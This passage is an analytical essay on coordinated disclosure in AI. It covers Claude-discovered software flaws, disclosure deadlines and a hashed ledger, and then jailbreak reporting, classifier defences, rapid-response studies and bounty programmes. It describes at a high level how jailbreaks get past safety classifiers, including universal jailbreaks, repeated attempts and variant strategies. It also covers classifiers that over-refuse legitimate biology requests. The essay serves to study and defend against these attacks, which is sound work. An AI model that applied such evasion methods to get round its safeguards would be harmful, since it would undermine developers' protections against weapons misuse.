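A single deadline is easier to run than deadlines that vary with severity. Project Zero reports only flaws that it considers substantially severe, so ranking them would gain it little, and it doesn't have to argue with vendors over the ranking. Anthropic will have those arguments, but according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, it will generally accept the maintainer's rating. A maintainer can therefore gain 15 days by rating a flaw "medium" instead of "high". Garrity also notes that Claude had overestimated the severity of its findings compared with outside reviewers, so maintainers will often have good grounds to disagree.

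### Can maintainers keep up?

Shorter deadlines help only if vendors can work faster. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reported a warning from Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, that the new policy would add to the pressure until maintainers "burn out and give up". According to the same article, the security company VulnCheck counted 100,000 vulnerabilities discovered in 2026, more than double the total for 2025. Josh Bressers, who directs coordinated disclosure at VulnCheck, said that organisations are well past the point where they can simply "patch faster".

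This objection is partly arithmetic. Suppose a project can fix ten flaws a month and receives reports of fifteen. It falls five further behind each month whatever the deadline, and a shorter deadline only makes more of the unfixed flaws public. A deadline can push a reluctant company to hire engineers, but a volunteer with a full-time job elsewhere can't do that.

Silvanovich replied that volunteer projects were already meeting the new deadline. They had fixed all but one of the flaws Project Zero reported to them in 2026 in less than 30 days, and the other took 31. That is impressive, and it fits Project Zero's table, in which most of the year's overdue flaws were in Google's products. But Project Zero checks its reports carefully and makes them easy to reproduce, and maintainers may have handled them first because they came with a deadline. Its results are weaker evidence of how quickly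 a project can fix flaws when it receives dozens of vague reports from strangers with AI tools.

Jeremy Stanley, who maintains large open-source projects and coordinates their vulnerability reports, had described that flood in April. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) wrote that his projects' processes were "bursting at the seams" from trying to handle the reports in private. In an earlier message, which Walton (2026) quotes in the same discussion, Stanley was tempted to give up embargoes for any flaw found with a language model, on the assumption that others could easily find it too. A heavy workload can therefore also be a reason for less secrecy, because private handling takes extra effort and a maintainer who works in public can accept help from anyone.

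Stanley also worried that maintainers might break their own embargoes by using AI to write patches and advisories. If the AI provider trains its next model on their messages, that model might help another user find the flaw. He did not know how long this would take or how often it happens. He proposed avoiding AI help during an embargo, but that help is one of the few things that could make a 30-day deadline achievable.

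Anthropic tries to reduce maintainers' work by including a suggested patch where it can and agreeing on a pace with them before sending many reports to one project. The suggested patches still need checking. Walton argued that a project that relies on AI to find and sort flaws needs a thorough set of tests, since few people will be watching the AI's changes. Many small projects do not have thorough tests.

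### 5,087 reports and 629 patches

Anthropic publishes running totals for its search for flaws in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the reports, and Anthropic knew of patches for 629 (about 12%) of the reported flaws.

Most of the reports were fairly new, so this percentage is weaker evidence that maintainers are overwhelmed than it seems. Anthropic had sent only 1,596 by the time of Garrity's analysis in June, so at least two-thirds of the November total went out after that. Some reports were only a few days old. If every maintainer took 60 days to fix a flaw and Anthropic had sent most of its reports in the last 60 days, most of the flaws would be unpatched even though no maintainer was late. A fairer test would count how many of the flaws reported at least 90 days earlier had been fixed, but the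 headline totals do not include this.

The count is hard to interpret for other reasons too. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without review by an outside security firm, sometimes because maintainers asked for them, and it warns that these may include false alarms that need no patch. Some maintainers decide not to fix a real flaw because it lies outside what their software is supposed to protect against. Anthropic can also miss a patch. On the other hand, it counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases the fix, although many users may not have installed it.

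Anthropic's *About this dashboard* says that three of the totals, including the number of reports, fell between October and November because the company stopped counting duplicates. It had discovered that many of the findings it had reported repeated other findings of its own. Maintainers had presumably spent time on some of those duplicates. This also shows how easily one organisation can find the same flaw twice without noticing, which makes it harder to count rediscoveries by others.

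The reported flaws come from a much longer list of 37,966 candidates. A candidate can be any crash or suspicion that a model produced, so many may not be real. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94% of them, but Anthropic prioritizes the most serious ones, so the rest may be less reliable. Anthropic says it has not yet reported many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity.

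The disclosure deadline starts only when Anthropic sends the report. Until then, a flaw can sit in the backlog for months while other people use their own models to search the same code. Garrity estimated in June that the backlog would take about 2.4 years to clear at the rate at that time. Between then and November, the number of candidates grew by about 15,000 and the number of reports by about 3,500. For flaws in the backlog, Anthropic's ability to check and report them matters more than whether the deadline is 30 or 90 days.

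### A public list of sealed findings

Because of embargoes, outsiders usually can't tell how many flaws a finder is holding or whether it meets its own deadlines. Anthropic addresses this with a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November. Each entry contains a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from a document. Changing a single letter of the document changes the fingerprint completely. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from its fingerprint, or to write a different document with the same fingerprint.

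For the router flaw, Anthropic would write a file containing the product, the location of the mistake, a description, the steps to reproduce the attack and other details. It would compute the file's hash with SHA-3-512, a standard function, and publish only the hash and a date. After reporting the flaw to the manufacturer, it would add the severity ratings and the date of discovery. When the disclosure period ended, it would publish the file. Anyone could then compute the file's hash, and if it matched the published one, they would know that Anthropic had not changed the description since publishing the hash.

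The hash is weaker evidence of timing, because Anthropic takes each entry's date from its own records, and that date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. For independent proof, an outsider needs a copy of the ledger saved at the time. The ledger also cannot reveal a flaw that Anthropic never entered. If the company withdraws an entry before publishing the details, outsiders can see the withdrawal but cannot check what the entry contained.

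Even so, Garrity, who works for the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, found enough information in the ledger to criticise Anthropic. In June he counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day deadline without publication and another 168 that would reach it within 30 days. The list of fixed flaws had stood at 27 since the ledger's launch nearly three weeks earlier, although Anthropic had announced 88 published advisories.

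Garrity also found the policy hard to interpret. Anthropic said in one place that it aimed to share details after 90 days or when a patch came out, whichever was first. In another, it said it would usually wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. The company may have meant different levels of detail. Its November revision changes the numbers but keeps both statements.

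In November Anthropic acknowledged that it still had not published some high- and critical-severity flaws that were past the 90-day deadline, but it did not say how many. It gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days. Zorz observed that these flaws had already passed a deadline three times as long.

This delay can reasonably be defended, because publishing unfixed flaws in software run by volunteers could have exposed many users, and many of the maintainers may have been trying to keep up. But a vendor that sees Anthropic let one deadline pass has less reason to believe the next, especially if it is much shorter. Project Zero made its threat believable by publishing a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's patch, when waiting would have done almost no harm. Anthropic has to decide whether to do the same to maintainers with far fewer resources than Microsoft. Anyone with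 a copy of the ledger can count the entries that stay sealed.

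## Does publishing an AI flaw help defenders as much as publishing a software flaw?

When a finder publishes a flaw, both attackers and defenders learn about it. Coordinated disclosure is based on the assumption that defenders will usually gain more, at least if they have had time to prepare a fix. That assumption has some support for software, but it could fail for AI systems if defenders can do less with what they learn.

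### The Shevlane and Dafoe framework

Much of the early argument about publishing AI research borrowed from computer security. OpenAI took the phrase "responsible disclosure" from that field when it held back GPT-2. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, drew the opposite lesson when his team released a similar text generator in full, arguing that researchers need access to such tools to guard against them. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that conclusions from one field would hold in another, and listed the factors that decide whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more.

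Publication gives attackers little if they would have discovered the fact themselves or heard it from each other anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude one popular version of this argument, that another research group will soon publish the same thing, because every group that reasons this way would publish. They think a researcher should instead ask which decision she would want the whole field to make.

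Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. A finished exploit script requires almost no skill, while other results are useless without money, equipment or years of training. Publication therefore gives the most help to people who are skilled enough to apply a result but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Where it falls depends on what the researcher releases. A new scientific idea mostly helps people who are nearly experts, code helps the less skilled, and trained model weights help those who could not afford to train the model.

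Information meant for defenders can also help attackers. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a generator of fake news, and a detector for its articles. When the team discarded the articles that the detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Anyone with a copy of the detector could do the same. Similarly, Anthropic said in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes that a safeguard has to be more robust if users can see it, because they can then probe it. The company had hidden one of its safeguards for this reason, and apologised for doing so.

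The other factors concern defenders, who gain more from publication if it brings in many people to work on a solution, if an effective solution exists, and if that solution spreads easily. A website's owner can protect every visitor with one change to the code, but fixing a flaw in a common door lock requires action from the owner of every building that uses it.

A simplified calculation shows how these factors combine. Suppose 100 people would misuse a flaw if they knew about it. A share q of them would learn of it anyway, and a fix would stop a share f of their attacks. If the finder says nothing and nobody fixes the flaw, 100q attacks succeed. If she publishes it and this produces the fix, 100(1 − f) succeed. Publication then reduces attacks only if

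f > 1 − q

If 40 of the 100 attackers would find the flaw anyway, publishing it reduces successful attacks only if the resulting fix stops more than 60% of attempts. A fix that stops 90% cuts successful attacks from 40 to 10, while one that stops 30% lets them rise to 70. If a private report produced the same fix, the other 60 attackers would never learn of the flaw, and successful attacks would fall to 4 with the better fix or 28 with the worse one. Publishing is therefore worth the risk only if it leads to a better fix than a private report would, or gets the fix to more people.

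### Why software is a favourable case

Shevlane and Dafoe think these factors often favor publishing software flaws. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs update themselves. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw without help. Both f and q are therefore high in the calculation.

This description is a little too optimistic, because patches reach many devices slowly, but defenders usually have something to install, which is not true in every field.

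In 2003 the computer security researcher Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He wrote that no simple measure would fully prevent this except giving up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He had followed a norm that made sense for software, where a vendor can send out an update, but door locks can't be updated that way.

According to Shevlane and Dafoe, many misuses of AI resemble the lock problem because they exploit the way people normally deal with each other. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone and obtain money. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit too useful to give up. Software might detect the fake, but somebody would have to monitor phone calls to use it, and it would sometimes flag real callers. They add that publication may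 teach large technology companies little. These companies often have to build the defences, but they employ many AI researchers and could make the same discoveries on their own.

"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) tentatively concludes that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software vulnerabilities does. The paper supports this with examples but doesn't count how often harm occurs, and it leaves out the benefits of open science beyond security. Its conclusion may not apply to jailbreaks, because it covers research that people might misuse, while a jailbreak is a fault in one company's product that the company can respond to.

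### Five cases compared

Shevlane and Dafoe did not discuss jailbreaks, but their factors can be applied to jailbreaks and the other AI hazards. A *hosted* model runs on its developer's servers, and users reach it over the internet.

| Case | Would attackers learn of it anyway? | Who could use it? | Who would work on a fix? | Is there an effective fix? | How does the fix spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
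| Software bug | Often | Skilled attackers, or almost anyone once exploit code is public | The vendor, sometimes with outside help | Usually, a patch | By updates, often with a delay |
| Jailbreak of a hosted model | Often | Almost anyone with access to the model | Mainly the developer | Partly | To all users at once |
| Jailbreak of an open-weights model | Often, and they may not need it | Anyone who can run the model | The developer and companies that use the model | Only for people who want the safeguard | Not to copies that attackers hold |
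| Dangerous capability | Once they can use a similar model | Anyone with access to the model | The developer and likely targets | Sometimes, by limiting access or protecting targets | Quickly on the developer's servers, slowly among targets |
| Hazardous finding | Less often if it took rare expertise | People with the necessary skill and equipment | Other researchers and governments | Sometimes none | Often slowly |

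A jailbreak of a hosted model is the AI flaw that looks most like a software bug, but publishing it can add less for defenders. Unlike router owners, users of a hosted model have no patch to install, so a private report can provide most of the defensive benefit if the developer acts on it. Publication is still useful for putting pressure on a slow developer and for warning other companies whose models have the same weakness.

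Jailbreaks also vary in how much they help an attacker. When Google (2023) set the rules for rewarding reports about its AI products, it excluded harmful uses that were already possible with other tools, such as getting an answer that anyone could find online. This rule matches Shevlane and Dafoe's first factor. Some jailbreaks also make the model less accurate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic tested two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 with difficult science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. The gap between those results worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find other jailbreaks that reduced accuracy less.

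A dangerous capability is harder to compare with a software flaw because there may be no fault to repair, but the developer can limit who uses it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Anthropic released one model in two versions in June 2026. Fable 5, the version for general use, is blocked from cybersecurity tasks, while the other, a version of Mythos, lacks some of those safeguards. Announcing that such a capability exists can also give likely targets time to strengthen their systems.

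Hazardous findings vary most. If no treatment or other defence is possible, f is close to zero, and publication can only add attackers.

### What a developer changes when it fixes a jailbreak

A programmer can usually point to the lines of code that cause a software flaw. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a machine-learning model's weaknesses are harder to pinpoint because its behaviour comes from data rather than from a programmer's logic. A developer that learns of a jailbreak therefore tends to block the attack without removing whatever made it possible.

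The quickest fix is usually to update a *classifier*, a smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks those that look harmful. The developer retrains it on new examples of what to block and what to allow, then switches it on for everyone. The developer can also retrain the main model to refuse more reliably, but this costs more and takes longer. It can also ban people who repeatedly attempt jailbreaks, or relax the safeguards only for people whose identity and work it has checked, as Anthropic does in a programme for life scientists.

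All three methods involve guessing what a user intends, and in some fields harmful and legitimate requests look much the same. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. To deal with this uncertainty, Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier then often reaches only this harmless material.

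That margin burdens the people whose requests fall within it. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the model's classifier at launch blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. The company then spent several weeks consulting experts, rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, the new version diverted about 85% fewer biology requests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so professional biologists cannot use Fable 5 for much of their work.

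In less sensitive products, classifiers can refuse far fewer harmless requests. An earlier version of Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this to 0.05% of real traffic. Per million conversations, that would cut refusals from 3,800 to 500. But harmful requests are rare. If ten of the million were truly dangerous and the classifier caught them all, 490 of the 500 refusals would still be for harmless requests.

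Software patches sometimes break things too, but they don't normally have to turn away legitimate users to work. In June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block one reported technique. The classifier stopped more than 99% of attempts but flagged routine coding requests more often. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and it accepts that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch.

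### Weights that people have already downloaded

These fixes work because every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's computers. Someone who has downloaded open weights can run the model without the classifier, has no account for the developer to close, and can keep using the old version after the developer releases a better-trained one. They can also *fine-tune* the model, or train it further on examples they choose, until it stops refusing.

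An attacker who can alter an open model to remove its safeguards has little use for a published jailbreak. The jailbreak mainly helps attackers who can run a downloaded model but do not know how to alter it, and even they may be able to get an altered copy from someone else. Publishing a jailbreak for an open model may therefore do less harm than publishing one for a hosted model of the same ability, but only because the open model's safeguards were already easy to remove.

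Some defenders still benefit when a jailbreak is published. A bank that uses an open model to answer customers' questions wants the safeguards to work, and it can put its own classifier in front of the model. This protects the bank's customers against the jailbreak, but not people who run the same model at home. The report may also help the developer train its next model, but the developer cannot change the copies already in circulation.

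This limits how long a fix to a hosted model stays useful. In May 2026 *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclose.io project, covered a US government evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with open weights. Evaluators gave it 285 hacking challenges and judged it about eight months behind the best closed models at cybersecurity tasks. The newsletter concluded that organisations receiving vulnerability reports now have to account for "uncontrolled fine-tunes" of such models.

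If that gap stayed the same, a safeguard that kept attackers from using a new hacking ability would protect against it for about eight months. After that, attackers could download a model with a similar ability and remove its safeguards. The delay is still valuable if software vendors use it to fix their products. But the estimate comes from one evaluation in one field, and the gap could be quite different in biology.

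### Google's case against paying for jailbreaks

People disagree about whether hosted models can be fixed quickly enough to make reports worthwhile. Google began rewarding reports of bugs in its generative AI products in October 2023 but excluded jailbreaks. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives three reasons for the exclusion. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, so its harm is hard to judge. It is also hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters because Google pays only the first person to report a bug. Finally, any model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so preventing them all could be infeasible.

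Google's staff also had trouble reproducing reports about AI products, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. If a prompt works once in a hundred attempts, the staff would have to try it about 300 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it work. After 50 failures, they could not tell whether the report was false or they had been unlucky.

Google again excluded jailbreaks when it set up a separate reward programme for AI in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company as saying that such a programme isn't "the right format" for problems with a model's content. Google asked people to report these problems through its products instead, and said that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts".

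Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) quote that last remark in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* and disagree, replying that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both have found universal jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. Two British government bodies, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, have also backed reward programmes. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports their suggestion that such programmes could help in much the same way as vulnerability disclosure helps ordinary software.

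Two of Google's reasons have little to do with whether jailbreaks can be fixed. Instructions for a weapon can hurt people far outside the session in which a user obtained them. Duplicate reports are a real difficulty, but they are a reason for Google to change how it pays people, or to accept reports without paying. The claim that there are infinitely many jailbreaks is more serious, and researchers have measured some of the factors it depends on.

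### Blocking a class from one example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested the idea behind Barton-Cooper and Gleave's reply. They built a defence from as little as one successful example of each of six known jailbreak strategies. A language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each strategy, aimed at different harmful requests, and the researchers trained a classifier on these and on harmless requests. They tested the defence on three models, including GPT-4o.

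The classifier cut the success rate of new attacks that used the same strategies by 99.6% on average. For altered versions of those strategies, which it had not been trained on, it cut the rate by 93.6%. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. Without the imitations, about 12% of all attacks succeeded, compared with 1.3% when the researchers used the full number of them.

These are large effects, but an attacker can try more than once. Suppose an altered jailbreak worked half the time before the update. A 93.6% cut would lower that to 3.2%, but an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would still have about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. With the 99.6% cut, the chance would be about 10%. Real attempts are not independent, and the developer may ban an account well before its fiftieth attempt, so the developer needs both the classifier and the account controls.

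The researchers, not real attackers, chose the altered versions, and they did so without studying the new classifier for gaps. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who knew how the defence worked might design around it. They also assume the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, and they think rapid response suits cases in which each failure does little harm. If a single answer could help someone cause a disaster, blocking later requests would be too late to prevent it.

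*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) gives some idea of how quickly a defense can adapt to new jailbreaks. It describes a classifier that reached its best performance against most new kinds of jailbreak after very few rounds of training, with a median of two. The classifier still scored 85% on familiar prompts, using a measure that reflects both missed attacks and false alarms.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the security company Sangfor has used in a commercial product since April 2026. Once staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples, AI agents write about 4,000 training samples, check them and retrain the classifier. This takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take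 over.

These are the company's own figures, and it also decided when a threat counted as dealt with. Some of the threats it handles are new kinds of forbidden content, such as help with gambling, rather than new jailbreaks. Even so, a day is much shorter than the 30 to 90 days that finders give software vendors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right that a developer can often block a known class of jailbreak quickly.

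### What happens after the fix

Google could accept all of this and reply that attackers will move on to another class. Barton-Cooper and Gleave provide some evidence for that reply, mentioning research by one of them that combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Many of these may belong to a few classes that a classifier could learn, but the number is still concerning.

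Rescorla raised the same doubt about software flaws. For jailbreaks, it is useful to measure how much harder the next one is to find after developers improve their defences. Cunningham and colleagues invited people to attack successive versions of Anthropic's classifiers and try to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

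The earlier system had 13 high-risk jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts. Its replacement, which judged each answer together with the request that led to it, had two in 226,000, or about half the rate. This difference could be chance, since the old rate would have produced only about four in 226,000 attempts. The hours people reported spending also suggest that the replacement was harder to jailbreak. Four jailbreaks got past the earlier system on all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work each. Only one got past the replacement on all eight, after 100 hours.

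In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that made the final version answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model. Anthropic's researchers ran these tests on their own company's product, but they also reported that experts outside the reward programme had found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and substantial effort. As such tools improve, 100 hours of human work may become a much weaker barrier.

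So Google is probably right that developers cannot prevent every jailbreak, and that some of the work is long-term. Anthropic could block almost all biology questions from the day it launched Fable 5, but needed weeks to let most of the harmless ones through again. This does not justify turning reports away, since software also has a constant supply of new flaws and vendors still fix the ones they hear about. Rapid response also makes each report more useful, because one example can help a developer block many related attacks. But the developer has to see that first example, which may come from an outsider who has no obvious way to send it.

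## What can someone who finds a jailbreak do with it?

Suppose an independent researcher finds a universal jailbreak. It makes a hosted model give detailed answers about growing and spreading dangerous pathogens, and a quick test suggests it also works on a rival company's model. She wants both companies to block it, and she would like credit and perhaps money. She could apply to a bounty programme, use an open reporting form, write to a general safety address, go to a coordinator, or post the jailbreak on social media. Depending on which she chooses, the second company may never hear from her, and she may never be allowed to publish.

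### Bounties for accepted applicants

Companies began paying for jailbreaks only recently. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that in August 2024 no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. Anthropic was about to test an invitation-only programme that would pay up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks.

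Anthropic and OpenAI both now run continuous programmes for jailbreaks that defeat their biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) requires a researcher to apply and, if accepted, to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). She then receives a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a version of the latest model with its current classifiers. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. It decides the award at its sole discretion, using an internal rubric.

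OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary programme for GPT-5.5 into a permanent private one in July and doubled the reward to $50,000. It too selects applicants and requires an NDA. The earlier rules, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), required participants to find a single prompt that got the model to answer all five of the company's biology questions in a new chat without triggering moderation.

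A participant in Anthropic's programme may tell people that it exists and that she takes part, but she may not disclose any jailbreak without the company's express consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. She must also keep the questions and the details of the classifiers secret. OpenAI's April rules placed all prompts, answers, findings and communications under an NDA, and its July announcement requires an NDA without describing the contents. Neither company's page gives an end date for the secrecy, so it is not an embargo in CERT/CC's sense.

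Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is legally unclear whether a participant may warn other developers whose models have the same weakness. Anthropic's wording covers any disclosure outside the programme, so she would be wise to ask before telling the second company. She could also tell it before signing anything, if she can find out whom to contact.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe both programmes as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the companies mention only biology on their own pages. A researcher whose jailbreak produces instructions for a nerve agent therefore can't be sure that either programme would accept the jailbreak.

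### An open channel for cyber jailbreaks

She would have had a much easier time if her jailbreak had made Claude Fable 5 write malware. Anthropic has opened a programme for reporting jailbreaks that get past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. It runs on HackerOne, a platform that hosts bounties for many companies. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone may submit a report without an NDA. Researchers may publish once they agree the timing with Anthropic, and are explicitly free to tell other affected companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

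Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. The US government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged cyber jailbreak, so Anthropic had a strong reason to show that it handled such reports well. They see no sign that the severity of the risk explains the different terms.

The timing fits their explanation, but there are also better reasons for secrecy in biology. Someone who learns that a model can attack a particular program may be able to patch it, but nobody can fix the human body's vulnerabilities in the same way. Many of the tasks that the cyber classifiers block are also part of a security professional's normal job, so outsiders have a legitimate interest in knowing where the limits are. These differences could justify keeping a biological jailbreak secret for longer and disclosing less detail afterwards.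 They don't explain why a participant should need permission to warn another developer privately.

### Writing to the safety team

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the researcher has nowhere safe to report a weapons jailbreak directly if a company rejects her application or she refuses to sign. This is slightly too strong for Anthropic, whose *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) invites anyone to email jailbreaks to a safety address, with enough detail for staff to reproduce them.

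It is unclear what she could expect in return. In the same policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish, asks only to coordinate the timing, and promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies. But the policy covers technical faults in Anthropic's websites and systems and excludes adversarial testing of models, so these promises may not apply to jailbreaks. If they do, she must still keep quiet until Anthropic gives her written notice. The policy sets no deadline for that notice, so Anthropic could block publication indefinitely by never replying.

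Someone who finds a jailbreak may also be unsure where to report it. The rules for Anthropic's public security bounty, dated May 2026, exclude jailbreaks as well and direct people to a different mailbox. Longpre and colleagues found that developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report.

| Route | Who may submit | What it covers | Reward | Publication | Telling rival developers |
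|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Accepted applicants under an NDA | Universal jailbreaks that answer its biological questions | Up to $35,000 | Only with consent, even after a fix | No clear permission |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Accepted applicants under an NDA | Universal jailbreaks that pass its biology challenge | $50,000, with smaller awards for partial success | NDA with no stated end | No clear permission |
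| Anthropic's cyber channel | Anyone | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None | Yes, at an agreed time | Yes |
| Anthropic's safety addresses | Anyone | Any jailbreak | None mentioned | Unclear | Unclear |

Other companies offer less. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to a safety address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

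The two also tried Google's in-product reporting, which the company had recommended instead of a bounty. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a form about illegal content. Neither option has a place to explain how the jailbreak works. A developer needs to know the method to block related attacks, and one bad answer may not reveal it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence. Legal scholars have warned that when a company documents a risk, it creates a record people could later use to prove negligence. But outsiders can't distinguish a company that fears lawsuits from one with too few staff to reply.

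### Coordinators and social media

The researcher could ask a coordinator to contact both companies. CERT/CC accepts reports about any organisation's systems. FLARE-AI, a tool that Longpre and colleagues built, can send one report to CERT/CC and several developers. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues consulted did not know about these options. They knew even less about CERT/CC and similar bodies than software security experts did.

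Her last option is to post the jailbreak on social media. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider this unsafe if the jailbreak is powerful, because attackers can use it before the developer responds. However, she gets credit immediately, and everyone affected hears about it at once.

A public claim can also be hard to check. Soon after Fable 5 was released, somebody claimed to have bypassed its safeguards, and Anthropic disputed the claim. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* observed that such disputes usually involve little reproducible evidence from either side, and that people decide whom to believe by reputation. A finder who wants to be believed may feel pressed to release the working prompt, as finders of software flaws felt pressed to release exploit code.

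### How many companies accept jailbreaks?

Two studies have looked beyond the best-known developers. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They took the companies from product lists published by Gartner, a market research firm, and looked for policies on each company's website, on the main bounty platforms and in the standard file where websites list a security contact. They recorded what each policy covered and used archived copies to trace changes up to August 2025.

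They found no reporting channel for 96 of the companies (36%). Another 40% paid for reports of security flaws, but only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaks, and only three of those accepted reports of them. By contrast, all nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data through an AI system, a more familiar kind of security failure, accepted reports of it.

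When companies explained why they excluded AI flaws of any kind, eight said the flaws had no demonstrable security impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said the flaws were difficult to reproduce. Two, including OpenAI, said they could not patch them. OpenAI said such problems "cannot be fixed directly". It now offers $50,000 for one type of jailbreak, so it evidently finds some reports useful anyway.

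The study probably undercounts the companies that would act on a jailbreak. Piao and colleagues could not see the scope of private programmes, where Anthropic and OpenAI handle biological jailbreaks. A company may also accept reports of AI flaws that its policy doesn't mention. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, had fixed flaws of this kind. But someone who finds a jailbreak reads the same public pages as the researchers did, and would have the same trouble knowing whether a report was welcome.

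In their survey, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems in more detail. These included forms from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, coordinators such as CERT/CC, and public databases of AI incidents. The researchers recorded what each form asked for and what happened to a report afterwards, and consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations. Security researchers among the experts used early versions of FLARE-AI to report real flaws they had already found.

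Three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. One of OpenAI's forms had seven fields, while one from the research organisation MITRE had 53. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to, though the people who receive reports consider this critical for deciding what to handle first.

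Nine out of 12 is a poor guide to the options of a researcher with a biological jailbreak. Five of the nine systems belong to coordinators, incident databases or other organisations that collect reports about anybody's products, and another is a bounty programme run by Mozilla. The other three are developers' forms, mainly for ordinary security flaws. The survey does not appear to include the closed biology bounties, which would score badly on publication. It also found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could share the weakness. Forms also change quickly. In May, Anthropic (2026) closed the general disclosure programme that the survey cites and moved its reports to the public bounty.

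### Should a fixed jailbreak stay secret?

There is a good case for keeping a dangerous jailbreak secret until the developer has blocked it, because almost anyone who can type could use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that NDAs address this risk, and object mainly to what happens after the block.

A developer could answer that a fixed jailbreak is still useful to attackers. As the tests of rapid response showed, a new classifier usually blocks altered versions of an attack less reliably than the original. Someone who reads about the original could therefore find a working version faster. The test questions are sensitive too, because they indicate which facts the developer considers most dangerous, and a new participant who had already seen them could prepare.

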